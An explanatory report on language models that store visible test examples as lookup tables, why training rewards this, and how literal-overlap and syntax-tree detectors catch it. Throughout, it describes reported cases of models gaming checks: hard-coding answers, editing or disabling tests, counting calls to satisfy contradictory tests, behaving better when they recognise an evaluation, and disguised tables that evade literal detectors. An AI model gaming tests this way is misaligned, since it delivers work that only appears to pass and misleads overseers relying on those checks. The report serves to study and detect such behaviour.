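# Penalising lookup tables and input-output overlap in programs written by language models, and whether the penalties track generalisation

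## What does it mean for a program to memorise its examples?

Programming by example is the task of writing a program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs, with little or no description of what the program is for. One of its most popular applications is FlashFill, which writes small programs for spreadsheets such as Excel from very few examples (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024, *Automatic Programming*). Language models now do the same task in general-purpose languages such as Python. Writing code that a set of tests will check is a similar task, since a test is usually an input with its expected output.

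A language model asked to write a program that fits a set of input-output pairs can work out the general rule behind them, or it can write the pairs into the program as a lookup table. Both programs score perfectly on the pairs, but only the first is much use on a new input. A fairly natural proposal is to look for stored examples in the program's text and penalise them, either when choosing among candidate programs or when training the model. Whether programs with smaller penalties also do better on new inputs is a separate question, and the answer depends first on what counts as memorising.

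The *visible examples* are the pairs or tests that the model, or the search procedure around it, can see or is scored on. *Held-out examples* are pairs that the tester keeps back. A program *generalises* if it gives correct outputs on inputs outside the visible examples. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024), the system may pick any program ρ for which ρ(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ on every visible pair, and it succeeds if ρ also gives the right outputs on hidden inputs X′. It can check ρ only against the visible pairs.

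### Four programs for the same three pairs

Suppose the visible pairs are 2→5, 3→10 and 7→50, and the person who set the task has n² + 1 in mind, so that the unseen input 4 should give 17. Here are four programs:

```python
def a(n): return n*n + 1
def b(n): return {2: 5, 3: 10, 7: 50}.get(n, 0)
def c(n): return n*n + 1 + (n-2)*(n-3)*(n-7)
def d(n): return n*n + 1 if is_prime(n) else n*n
```

All four programs pass. Program (a) implements the rule. Program (b) stores the three pairs in a dictionary and returns 0 for any other input, so it returns 0 for the input 4.

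Program (c) is a table disguised as a formula. The product (n−2)(n−3)(n−7) is zero only at 2, 3 and 7, so the extra term vanishes on the visible inputs and makes the output wrong everywhere else. At 4, the term is 2 × 1 × (−3) = −6, and the output is 11. The table is harder to spot when the same function is multiplied out as `n*n*n - 11*n*n + 41*n - 41`, because none of the six visible numbers then appears as a constant.

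Program (d) stores no examples and adds the 1 only when n is prime. The visible inputs all happen to be prime, so it matches every visible example, but it returns 16 when n is 4.

Infinitely many other programs fit the same three pairs. Multiplying the extra term in (c) by any number k gives a program that still fits them and outputs 17 − 6k at 4. Setting k = (17 − v)/6 makes that output any chosen value v, so the visible pairs do not constrain the output at 4. A fourth pair would not solve this in general, because the extra term can be given another factor that is zero at the new input.

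Differences between programs matter here only if they change the output for some input. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) gives the pairs 2→4, 3→9 and 4→16, for which x × x and x × (x × 1) are equally acceptable because they behave alike on every input. Other programs agree on the examples but give different outputs on other inputs. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, calls this ambiguity the main obstacle in programming by example. The usual response is to rank the candidates, often with the simplest first.

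*SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many programs fit the examples for one task in a small language built for string editing. The task was to split a string at the boundaries of its first four words and put commas there. By the paper's upper estimate, about 10⁴² programs fit the first example, 10²⁰ fit the first two, 304,128 fit the first four, and 18 fit the first twelve. With two examples, the synthesiser returned a program similar to program (d). It took the first two characters of the string as the first word, because both strings happened to have two characters before the first separator. Even after nine examples, the synthesiser was still producing programs that fitted the examples but missed the rule.

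Wang and colleagues use a classical result from learning theory to work out how many examples would be enough:

m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of programs remaining, ε is the tolerated error rate on new inputs, and δ is the tolerated chance of ending up with a program whose error rate is higher than ε. With 18 programs left, ε at 5% and δ at 2%, the formula gives 137 further examples, or 149 in all. Right after the first example, with 10⁴² programs left, it gives about 2,000 more.

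Ordinary synthesisers work from a handful of examples. With two to ten examples per task on Wang and colleagues' two benchmarks, the synthesisers found the intended program for 0 of 16 tasks on one and 36 of 59 on the other. With the extra examples that the formula required, they found it for 14 and 53.

The string language in the word-splitting task, unlike Python, has no branches or dictionaries, so a lookup table for two different outputs cannot be written in it. In Python, |H| is infinite before the first example and, as the family built on (c) shows, remains infinite after any number of examples, so the formula gives no answer. Any reason to prefer (a) must therefore come from something other than the examples.

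### Storing, passing and generalising

Whether a program stores its examples, whether it passes them, and whether it generalises are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The four programs show the differences. The last column gives the number of wrong answers for the whole-number inputs from 1 to 100.

| Program | Stores visible examples? | Passes them? | Output at 4 | Wrong on 1–100 |
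|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) rule | no | yes | 17 | 0 |
| (b) dictionary | yes, openly | yes | 0 | 97 |
| (c) disguised table | yes, in disguise | yes | 11 | 97 |
| (d) prime test | no | yes | 16 | 75 |

A *lookup table* is code that stores visible inputs with their outputs and returns the stored output, as (b) does. *Special-casing* means using branches that recognise particular visible inputs and return prepared answers, in a program that may otherwise compute its answers. *Hard-coding* covers both, and also programs that just print the expected answers.

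*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports an example from the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The model had to write a function that takes a list and a string. It wrote one branch that returns `('WEB', 'is', 'best')` if the list is `["WEB", "is"]`, and another that returns `('We', 'are', 'Developers')` if the list is `["We", "are"]`. The function never uses the string, and both outputs are written into the code rather than computed, so it is a two-row lookup table written as branches.

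Logicians have long distinguished between defining a concept by its extension, a list of the things that fall under it, and defining it by a rule that decides membership. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to puzzles in which a model is given descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and must write a logical rule for the eastbound ones. In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. The model could answer with a rule, "A train is eastbound if it has a red car", or with a one-entry list, "train0 is eastbound". A checker that tests only *extensional* correctness, meaning the right label on each listed case, accepts both.

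Helff and colleagues also found a list written in the form of a rule. GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any other car on a list ending with car10_1. Each name refers to one particular car in the puzzle, so the rule only lists individual cars. It differs from the plain list roughly as (c) differs from (b).

Programs (b), (c) and (d) are all *false passes*, meaning that they pass every visible example but fail a held-out one. The definition does not specify why a program fails. In automatic bug repair, the same problem is called test-data overfitting, which Lyu and colleagues describe as a repair passing the given tests but not others.

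False passes of the (d) kind are common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small code model by reinforcement learning on MBPP tasks, rewarding any program that passed the roughly three tests supplied with each task. Zhang then ran about a hundred extra tests per task, and 8.82% of the rewarded programs failed them. An audit of all 2,821 failing programs found that about 48% were truly wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct programs or used invalid inputs. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts. On the task that persistently produced the most of them, all 55 were different, and a targeted search found no signs of cheating, so a detector of stored examples would have found nothing.

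*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) has a smaller but more varied sample. It gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems and hid up to ten of the tests for each problem. Only fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but not the hidden ones, and just half of those had hard-coded answers. Of the other seven, three used heuristics that suited the tests (a typical one would use brute force on small inputs and return a fixed answer on large ones), three were correct algorithms that ran too slowly, and one missed an edge case.

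The reverse mismatch also occurs. Some of the hard-coded programs in *EvilGenie* stored answers to only a few of the visible tests and failed the rest, so storing answers does not guarantee passing. Three others passed every test, including the hidden ones, all on problems whose tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. It is also easy to write a program that stores every example and still generalises. Changing the default in (b) from 0 to `n*n + 1` makes the dictionary redundant, and the program then returns 17 for an input of 4.

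How well a program generalises also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Wang and colleagues define a program's error as the probability that it differs from the target on an input drawn from some distribution. Program (d) is wrong three times in four on inputs drawn from 1 to 100, but never wrong if only primes are drawn. Held-out tests are a sample from such a distribution, and sometimes a poor one. In three cases in *EvilGenie*, a heuristic from Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general.

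The task's author, not the pairs themselves, makes 17 the right answer at 4, and a model has to guess the author's intention. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, tested how well models guess. "Remove duplicates from a list" can mean keeping the order of first appearance, so that [3, 1, 3, 2] becomes [3, 1, 2], or returning the values sorted, which gives [1, 2, 3]. Across 20 such ambiguities, they kept the description and three visible inputs fixed, changed only the expected outputs to fit one rule or the other, and checked each program on 30 new inputs. The best of five models followed both rules in 65.8% of cases, but wrote both programs correctly every time when the prompt stated the rules. One of the weaker models answered both versions of the duplicates task with `list(set(data))`, which stores no examples but doesn't reliably produce either order.

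In research on code models, "memorisation" can also mean reciting solutions from the pretraining data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, measure something close to this with their Harmful Memorization Index (first named the Memorization Risk Index). They change one piece of logic in a known problem and ask the model to solve the altered version. The index multiplies the similarity of the model's new answer to the old solution by the relative drop in accuracy from the old problems to the altered ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on BigCodeBench, a set of harder Python tasks, that is 0.213 × 0.444, or about 0.095. A high value means that the model tends to fail while staying close to the familiar solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not prove the problem was in the training data. Reciting a solution also differs from storing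 the visible examples, because a recited solution may be a general program and a lookup table may contain nothing that the model saw in pretraining. From here on, memorising means storing visible examples.

### When the table is the rule

Some tasks have no rule beyond a table of answers. For the number of days in each month of an ordinary year, a typed-in list of twelve entries is a correct program. Suppose the visible pairs are January→31 and April→30. A table with only those two entries memorises them. A twelve-entry table taken from the calendar also contains both pairs, but it gives the right answer for the ten unseen months too. If all twelve months are visible, the memorised table and the correct program are the same text, and no unseen months remain for testing generalisation. A penalty on visible values that appear in the program would still apply to that text.

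Li and Ellis give an example from their experiments, with pairs such as NY→New York, CA→California and AK→Alaska. Their model answered with a dictionary of state names, using what it had learned about the world. A good answer to this task probably has to be a dictionary.

Tax rates are harder to capture with a general rule than months, because legislators keep adding exceptions. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks tied to particular languages and regions, includes a task on German VAT rates, which has no general solution. The instruction therefore specifies one version of the law and a list of products, and the tests cover only those. For tasks that do have a general solution, the benchmark uses new inputs in its tests to discourage hard-coding.

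A last case from *EvilGenie* falls between the two kinds. The tests for one problem required each answer to have a particular number of decimal places, which followed no pattern. Claude's program computed the answer, compared it with a list of known values, and printed the matching one in the required format, such as 33.4 or 929.0. Judged by its text, the program is special-casing, because it lists visible outputs one by one. Gabor and colleagues decided that it was not cheating, because the stored values determined only the formatting.

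## Why do language models write lookup tables instead of rules?

Writing a lookup table takes less work than finding a rule, because the model only has to copy the visible pairs from its prompt. The two usual ways of getting better programs from a model are to sample many programs and keep those that pass, and to train the model on whether its programs pass. Both treat tables and rules alike, so neither filters out the tables.

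### Keeping whatever passes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for one task, and a script keeps those that pass every visible example. On an easy task, the model might write the rule 60% of the time and a table 2% of the time. The script would then keep about 600 rules and 20 tables, so a program picked at random from these is very probably a rule. On a hard task, the rates might be 0.1% and 5%, so the script would keep about one rule and 50 tables. If the model never writes the rule, the script may keep only tables. Sampling ten times as many programs doesn't raise the expected share of rules, but it makes the script more likely to keep at least one, which a better selection method could then find.

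Developers often use the same filter to prepare training data, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) counted the cheating solutions that passed it. The tasks are arithmetic puzzles, such as using the numbers 3, 5 and 8 to make 64, for which a correct answer is (3 + 5) × 8. The model receives the puzzle in one file and its test in another, and it can rewrite both. It can cheat by changing the target to 16 and answering 3 + 5 + 8, or by making the test return True whatever the answer. Neither trick is a lookup table, but both pass the test without solving the original puzzle, and checking the answer against that puzzle always detects them.

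Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were cheats. The model occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution, which is the hard-task case described above.

### Rewarding whatever passes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies a similar filter during training. The model attempts each problem several times, a program such as a test suite assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

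Suppose a model finds the rule in 5% of its attempts at a problem, writes a table in 30%, and fails in 65%. Rules and tables both pass and earn a reward of 1, while failures earn 0. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, which here is 0.35. Rules and tables are both 0.65 above the average, so training strengthens each of these attempts equally, but there are six times as many tables as rules.

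The mix then gets worse. Imagine that the model has just three scores, one each for rule, table and failure, and that a softmax function (the usual way of turning scores into probabilities) decides how often each one occurs. The average change to a score in one training step is proportional to

p × (r − r̄)

where p is the current probability of that outcome, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. This gives 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 for the table and 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325 for the rule. The ratio of tables to rules depends on the gap between their scores, so it grows with every step. If one follows these updates through, the rule's share of attempts first rises, to nearly 6% when 60% of attempts pass, and then falls to about 3% when 95% pass. Tables make up the other 92%. The rule earns full reward every time it appears and still ends up rarer than it was at the start. With the two starting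 rates swapped, the rule would crowd out the table.

Tables also change which problems the model learns from. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, since none of them is better than the average. If 0.1% of attempts find the rule and each group has eight attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success. If another 5% of attempts pass by using a table, about a third of groups contain a passing table, so the model learns to write tables from problems that would otherwise have taught it almost nothing.

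What a real network learns on one problem affects the others, since it does not have three separate scores. Practice on easy problems could make the model better at finding rules on hard ones, but the habit of copying the examples could also spread, because it works on any problem where the examples are visible.

According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), the problem is intrinsic to current reinforcement learning, because almost no reward for a complex task is free of flaws and a stronger optimiser finds more of them. The three-score calculation suggests, however, that training can only strengthen a cheat that the model sometimes tries. The Countdown results mostly fit this. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, rewarding them for passing the editable test. Six got better at the puzzles without learning to cheat.

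They then took the models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on the 15,599 filtered solutions, and ran the reinforcement learning again. Cheating was still close to zero when this second stage began, but several models learned to cheat within about 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. Some models replaced correct solutions with cheating, much as the rule declines in the calculation. One likely reason such a rare cheat could spread is that the same few lines disable the test for every puzzle, while each puzzle needs its own correct expression.

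Even after the fine-tuning, the cheating rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at all three levels, though more slowly at 5%. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at roughly 50% with the larger shares.

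The best evidence that the filter caused the cheating comes from training on cleaned data. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, fewer than 200 of 15,599, before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

### From editing tests to copying them

The link to lookup tables comes from a further test by Khalifa and colleagues, on ordinary Python exercises from the HumanEval benchmark. They showed each model up to three tests per exercise and hid the rest. A second model, GPT-5-nano, then flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% before any of the training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.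 For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

The training puzzles had offered no tests worth copying, so the models were not repeating a method they had practised. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. That seems plausible, but the size of the effect is less certain. The percentages count only solutions that pass the visible tests, so a model that solves fewer problems without lookup tables will show a higher rate even if it writes no more tables than before. The flags are also imperfect. Their agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

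### What visible tests do to pass rates

A model cannot copy tests that it has never seen. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, measured how much seeing the tests improved the results of five fairly small models on the 148 hard tasks of BigCodeBench. They included none, about half or all of the tests in the prompt. In two further conditions, they also told the model not to use the tests to write its code. Every program had to pass the task's full set of tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

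| Tests in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Phi-4 | OpenCoder-8B | Ministral-8B | GPT5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 23.6 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| About half | 41.2 | 42.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 39.5 |
| About half, "must not use" | 40.5 | 39.9 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 37.8 |
| All | 50.7 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| All, "must not use" | 50.0 | 56.8 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 52.4 |

Pass rates roughly doubled when the models could see all the tests, and the prohibition hardly changed them. Four of the five models did slightly better with it. These results don't establish that hard-coding was widespread. The "all" condition had no held-out tests, so a lookup table and a correct program would have scored the same.

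The "about half" condition is more informative, because a program that only stored the visible tests would normally fail the hidden ones. For every model, seeing half of the tests produced between 60% and 64% of the gain from seeing all of them, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than storing answers. Most likely, the models learned from the tests what the task required, since BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its descriptions. For example, one description specifies data from "a given URL or local file", and all the models assumed an ordinary file path when they couldn't see the tests. The tests use addresses beginning with `file://`, and models that saw them wrote code to handle such addresses.

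Ben Sghaier and colleagues also read the programs for more than 30 tasks, chosen because the code differed a lot between conditions. They report a few cases of "test hard coding", a term they use more loosely than this report does. In one, OpenCoder's program had to raise an exception if some country data was missing. When OpenCoder was given all the tests, its program used an empty dictionary instead, apparently because one test contained an empty dictionary in the same place, and the program failed. Leakage from the tests into the code made the result worse, but the program stores no answers. They say they saw no overfitting to weak tests, and note that a benchmark with looser tests might well produce some.

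### Tests that contradict the task

Measuring exploitation directly requires tasks that an honest solution cannot pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. In one task, a function has to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The model is instructed to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any program that passes violates the instructions.

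The benchmark alters tests in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces a single expected output, for example turning f(2) = 4 into f(2) = 5. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds the false one beside it. A plain lookup table can pass the one-off version by storing the wrong answer for 2, but it cannot pass the conflicting version because it returns only one output per input. A model needs more elaborate code to pass that version. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second call. GPT-5 wrote a class of objects that compare as equal to any string.

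On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's models passed the one-off versions mainly by special-casing, so GPT-5 probably special-cased more than a third of the 349. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests instead. On 103 self-contained contest problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

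Zhong and colleagues found that how often models cheated on the conflicting contest problems depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the prompt asked only for an implementation of the specification and forbade editing the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt, which told them to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape the code to pass it, cut the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3, with no significant change in performance on the original problems.

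This result is compatible with Ben Sghaier and colleagues' finding that a prohibition had almost no effect, because the two experiments measure different things. A model can pass BigCodeBench through honest work, and reading the tests tells it more about the task whether or not it was allowed to look. It can pass ImpossibleBench only by exploiting the tests, and the strict prompt gives it an alternative. Zhong and colleagues also let models end the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by asking for human intervention, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

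Repeated failure seems to make models cheat more. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. *We need to RL less* relays an account of Anthropic research that may help explain this. In that account, when a model keeps failing tests on a task that seems impossible, internal activity resembling desperation appears, and the model becomes more inclined to tailor its code to the tests.

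In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution can pass the tests, however easy the original task was. Models cheated more often on its SWE-bench tasks when the original task was easy, but this is weak evidence against the idea that models write tables because the rule is too hard to find. Difficulty there mainly changes how much of the software a model must understand before it can cheat. Because honest solutions always fail, the cheating rates also do not show how often models hard-code in ordinary work. On the solvable problems in *EvilGenie*, hard-coded false passes were rare.

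### Models in 2026

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are now old models, and hacking rates on impossible coding tasks have fallen since, at least at Anthropic. *Reward Hacking* summarises the figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% without such a prompt and 37.5% with one. These figures include all kinds of hacking, so the rate of special-casing alone must be the same or lower.

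*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a more recent comparison from November, also covers shortcuts of every kind. It used an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all in most of the benchmark's environments.

Some of that improvement may come from the model recognising that it is being tested. In one environment built to tempt models into taking a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work. As a control, peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public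 benchmark, that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. The model cheated on that task, partly by tailoring its optimisations to the data used for scoring.

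## How can memorised examples be detected in a program's text?

A model that stores its examples usually writes their values into the code, so a script can look for them without running the program. The basic check counts the visible inputs and outputs that appear in the program as *literals*, meaning constants written directly in the source, such as 50 or "PS".

### Counting shared literals

The check has five steps.

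1. Parse the program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the structured form of the code that Python builds before running it. Comments vanish at this stage, so an honest program that quotes the examples in a comment does not cause a false alarm. Documentation strings stay in the tree, and the script should skip them.
2. Collect the literals. In Python's tree, −5 is a minus sign applied to 5, and [1, 2] is a list node holding two numbers, so the script has to reassemble such values.
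3. Normalise the literals and the examples so that equal values match. A test file may hold an answer as the text "50" followed by a line break, while the program contains the number 50.
4. Discard constants that turn up in all sorts of programs, such as 0, 1 and the empty string.
5. Work out what share of the remaining visible inputs appears among the literals, and do the same for the outputs.

Let L be the set of literals in the program, X the visible inputs, Y the visible outputs and C the common constants. The two shares, which together make up the *input-output overlap*, are

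input overlap = |L ∩ (X ∖ C)| / |X ∖ C|

output overlap = |L ∩ (Y ∖ C)| / |Y ∖ C|

where X ∖ C means the inputs that are not common constants, and the bars count the members of a set. If every visible output is a common constant, the second denominator is zero and there is no output score.

The running example has the visible inputs 2, 3 and 7 and the visible outputs 5, 10 and 50. With C = {0, 1}, the four programs and two of their variants score as follows.

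| Program | Literals | Input overlap | Output overlap | Wrong on 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) rule | 1 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| (b) dictionary | 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 50 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 97 |
| (b) with `n*n + 1` as its default | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 50 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0 |
| (c) disguised table | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 97 |
| (c) multiplied out | 11, 41 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 97 |
| (d) prime test | 1 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 75 |

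The disguised table contains the visible inputs but computes the outputs, so only the input overlap detects it. Multiplying out its brackets reduces both scores to zero. Program (d) also scores zero because it stores nothing, although it is usually wrong. The dictionary with the rule as its default has the worst possible overlap but makes no mistakes.

With examples this small, a trivial difference in style can change the score. Writing the rule as `n**2 + 1` introduces the literal 2, which is also a visible input, and raises its input overlap to 1/3. Program (d) has the same problem if its text includes the code for `is_prime`, which would normally start dividing at 2. Adding 2 to the common constants fixes both cases and leaves the dictionary at 2/2, but the check then has one fewer value to test.

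A stricter version counts how many visible inputs appear together with their own outputs, in the same dictionary entry or the same branch. The dictionary still scores 3/3, while a program that happens to contain a 2 in one place and a 50 in another scores 0.

### Structural signs

The structure of the code can suggest memorisation without matching any values. One sign is a chain of equality tests on the input, such as `if n == 2: return 5` followed by `elif n == 3: return 10`. Another is a dictionary indexed by the function's argument. A `return` or `print` that contains only a constant is also suspicious, as is a program that never reads its input.

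Constant returns can sometimes show whether a program has memorised its examples. A program that returns only constants cannot give more different answers than it has constants. Program (b) can return only 5, 10, 50 or 0, so it cannot be the rule for a task whose answers grow without limit. This check does not help if the task has only two possible answers.

Program (c) shows none of these signs, since it has no branches, no dictionary and no constant return. Program (d) has a branch, but the condition computes a property of n, and both arms compute their results.

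Legitimate code also compares inputs with literals. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, had to distinguish such code from cheating when they checked a small coding agent's work on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. Their rubric includes a category for fixes that special-case the reported failure and leave the underlying defect in place. The example is the condition `if has_symbol and self.rows >= 5`, which sends larger matrices to a different method. The reported failure begins at exactly size 5. The rubric exempts ordinary boundary conditions, branches for bugs that occur on only one platform, and constants that are the correct value. These exempt cases can look identical to the bad fix in the syntax tree.

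Kim and colleagues therefore use low-compute rules only to pick out candidates. A language model then compares each candidate with the reference fix and decides. They warn the model that most candidates are false positives and instruct it to answer "unclear" when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Detection on 173,561 attempts

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested features of this kind in *HACKTRACE*. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, attempt programming-contest problems in up to three turns, with feedback from the tests between turns. In one setting, the model could rewrite both its solution and the test file. In the other, the tests were read-only, so the model could cheat only in its solution. The dataset contains 173,561 attempts, including 101,744 from the read-only setting.

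GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts. It read the problem, the final files and the test results, then put each attempt into one of eight categories, including honest but wrong, hard-coded output and special-casing. It labelled every attempt in the read-only setting, but in the editable setting a rule labelled 36,661 attempts as honest because they had failed the tests and had not changed them. A human auditor, helped by a language model, reviewed a sample of 305 attempts and agreed with the labels on whether the model had taken a shortcut in 97% of them. They agreed on the exact category in only 78.5%, partly because the boundary between hard-coding and special-casing is unclear.

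How often the model hard-coded depended heavily on the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues told the model only that the tests were read-only, they saw no cheating in 160 attempts. When they added that a program which recognises the example inputs and prints the expected outputs would count as a success, about 22% of attempts on the test problems took a shortcut. Without that permission, the rate on the same problems was 0.9%, or 37 attempts out of 4,000. When the tests were editable, however, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" from the prompt did not reduce cheating, which was 16.3% with the phrase and 19.5% without it.

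To compare detectors, Jiang and colleagues use the *within-problem AUC*. For one problem, take every possible pair of one cheating attempt and one honest attempt, and see which of the two the detector scores higher:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the cheating attempts at a problem score 0.9 and 0.3 and the honest ones 0.4 and 0.1. The cheating attempt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The final figure is the mean AUC over all problems that have attempts of both kinds. The comparison stays within one problem because cheating is far more common on some problems than on others. If it mixed problems, a detector could do well just by recognising the problems where cheating is common.

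The main text-based detectors are logistic regressions, which give each feature a weight and turn the weighted sum into a probability. One of them uses seven features of the solution:

- the share of visible outputs that appear as literals
- the share of visible inputs that appear as literals
- whether the program reads its input
- the number of `print` statements with a literal
- the number of comparisons with a literal
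- the number of branches
- the length of the program

Another detector uses 15 features that Jiang and colleagues call AST features, and a third combines all 22 features. The table compares their within-problem AUC with that of three other detectors.

| Detector | Read-only tests | Read-only, passing programs only | Editable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 AST features | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.988 |
| 7 literal features | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.614 |
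| All 22 features | 0.973 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Word counts | 0.967 | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the program cheats | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.672 |
| Classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal states | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.981 |

The 15 features have an AUC of 0.500 on read-only tests because they describe changes to the test file, such as how many cases the model removed and whether it altered the checking logic. A read-only test file never changes, so every attempt gets the same score whatever the solution looks like. The result therefore doesn't show that code structure is useless for finding hard-coded answers. Adding the seven literal features raises the AUC to 0.973, and those seven do just as well on their own. On editable tests, the test-file features work better than the literal features, because nearly all the cheating there consists of test edits that the solution does not reveal.

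The middle column controls for another confound, which is whether a program passed the visible tests. In the read-only setting, most cheating programs passed and most honest ones failed, so pass status alone detects cheating with an AUC of 0.742. It can't distinguish between programs that all passed, but among those the literal features still reach an AUC of 0.983.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most hard-coded solutions in this setting are detectable from the text alone. That seems right, but the setting is very favourable to detection. The prompt had allowed hard-coding, so the model had no incentive to hide it, unlike a model that loses reward when a detector fires. About 93% of the cheating solutions on the read-only test problems named the shortcut in a comment, which probably explains much of the success of plain word counts. For the 37 shortcuts under the neutral prompt, they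 report results for detectors that read internal states, but not for the literal features.

A detector with a high AUC can also make a fair number of mistakes. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest programs, the 22-feature detector caught 88% of the hard-coded programs that passed the read-only tests. Allowing 5% false alarms raised that only to 90%, so about a tenth of these hard-coded programs had scores typical of honest ones.

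The share of flags that are correct depends on how common hard-coding is. Suppose a detector catches 88% of hard-coded programs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 22% of all programs are hard-coded, about 96% of its flags are correct. If 1% are hard-coded, which is close to the rate under the neutral prompt, fewer than half of its flags are correct.

### Why failed attempts belong in the training data

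Some programs store answers but still fail, like those in *EvilGenie* that covered only a few of the visible tests. A program that returns 5 for the input 2 and 0 for everything else passes one of the three running examples. Its input and output overlaps are both 1/3, and anyone reading it can see that it stores an answer.

Jiang and colleagues compare two ways of labelling training data for a detector. One labels every attempted shortcut as positive. The other does so only if the program also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one. The second scheme therefore labels a program negative if it stores a single answer and fails the visible tests, just as it does an honest program with a bug. These labels train the detector to accept some stored answers, and it may rely on signs that a program passes the visible tests.

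In the editable setting, the 22-feature detector ranked attempts above honest programs with an AUC of 0.991 when trained on all attempts. When it was trained only on successful exploits, its AUC was 0.246, so it usually ranked an attempt below an honest program. However, most of those attempts were test edits. For hard-coding in the read-only setting, the comparison covers detectors that read the model's internal states. Their AUC for telling failed attempts from honest failures fell less, by between 0.004 and 0.15 depending on the detector.

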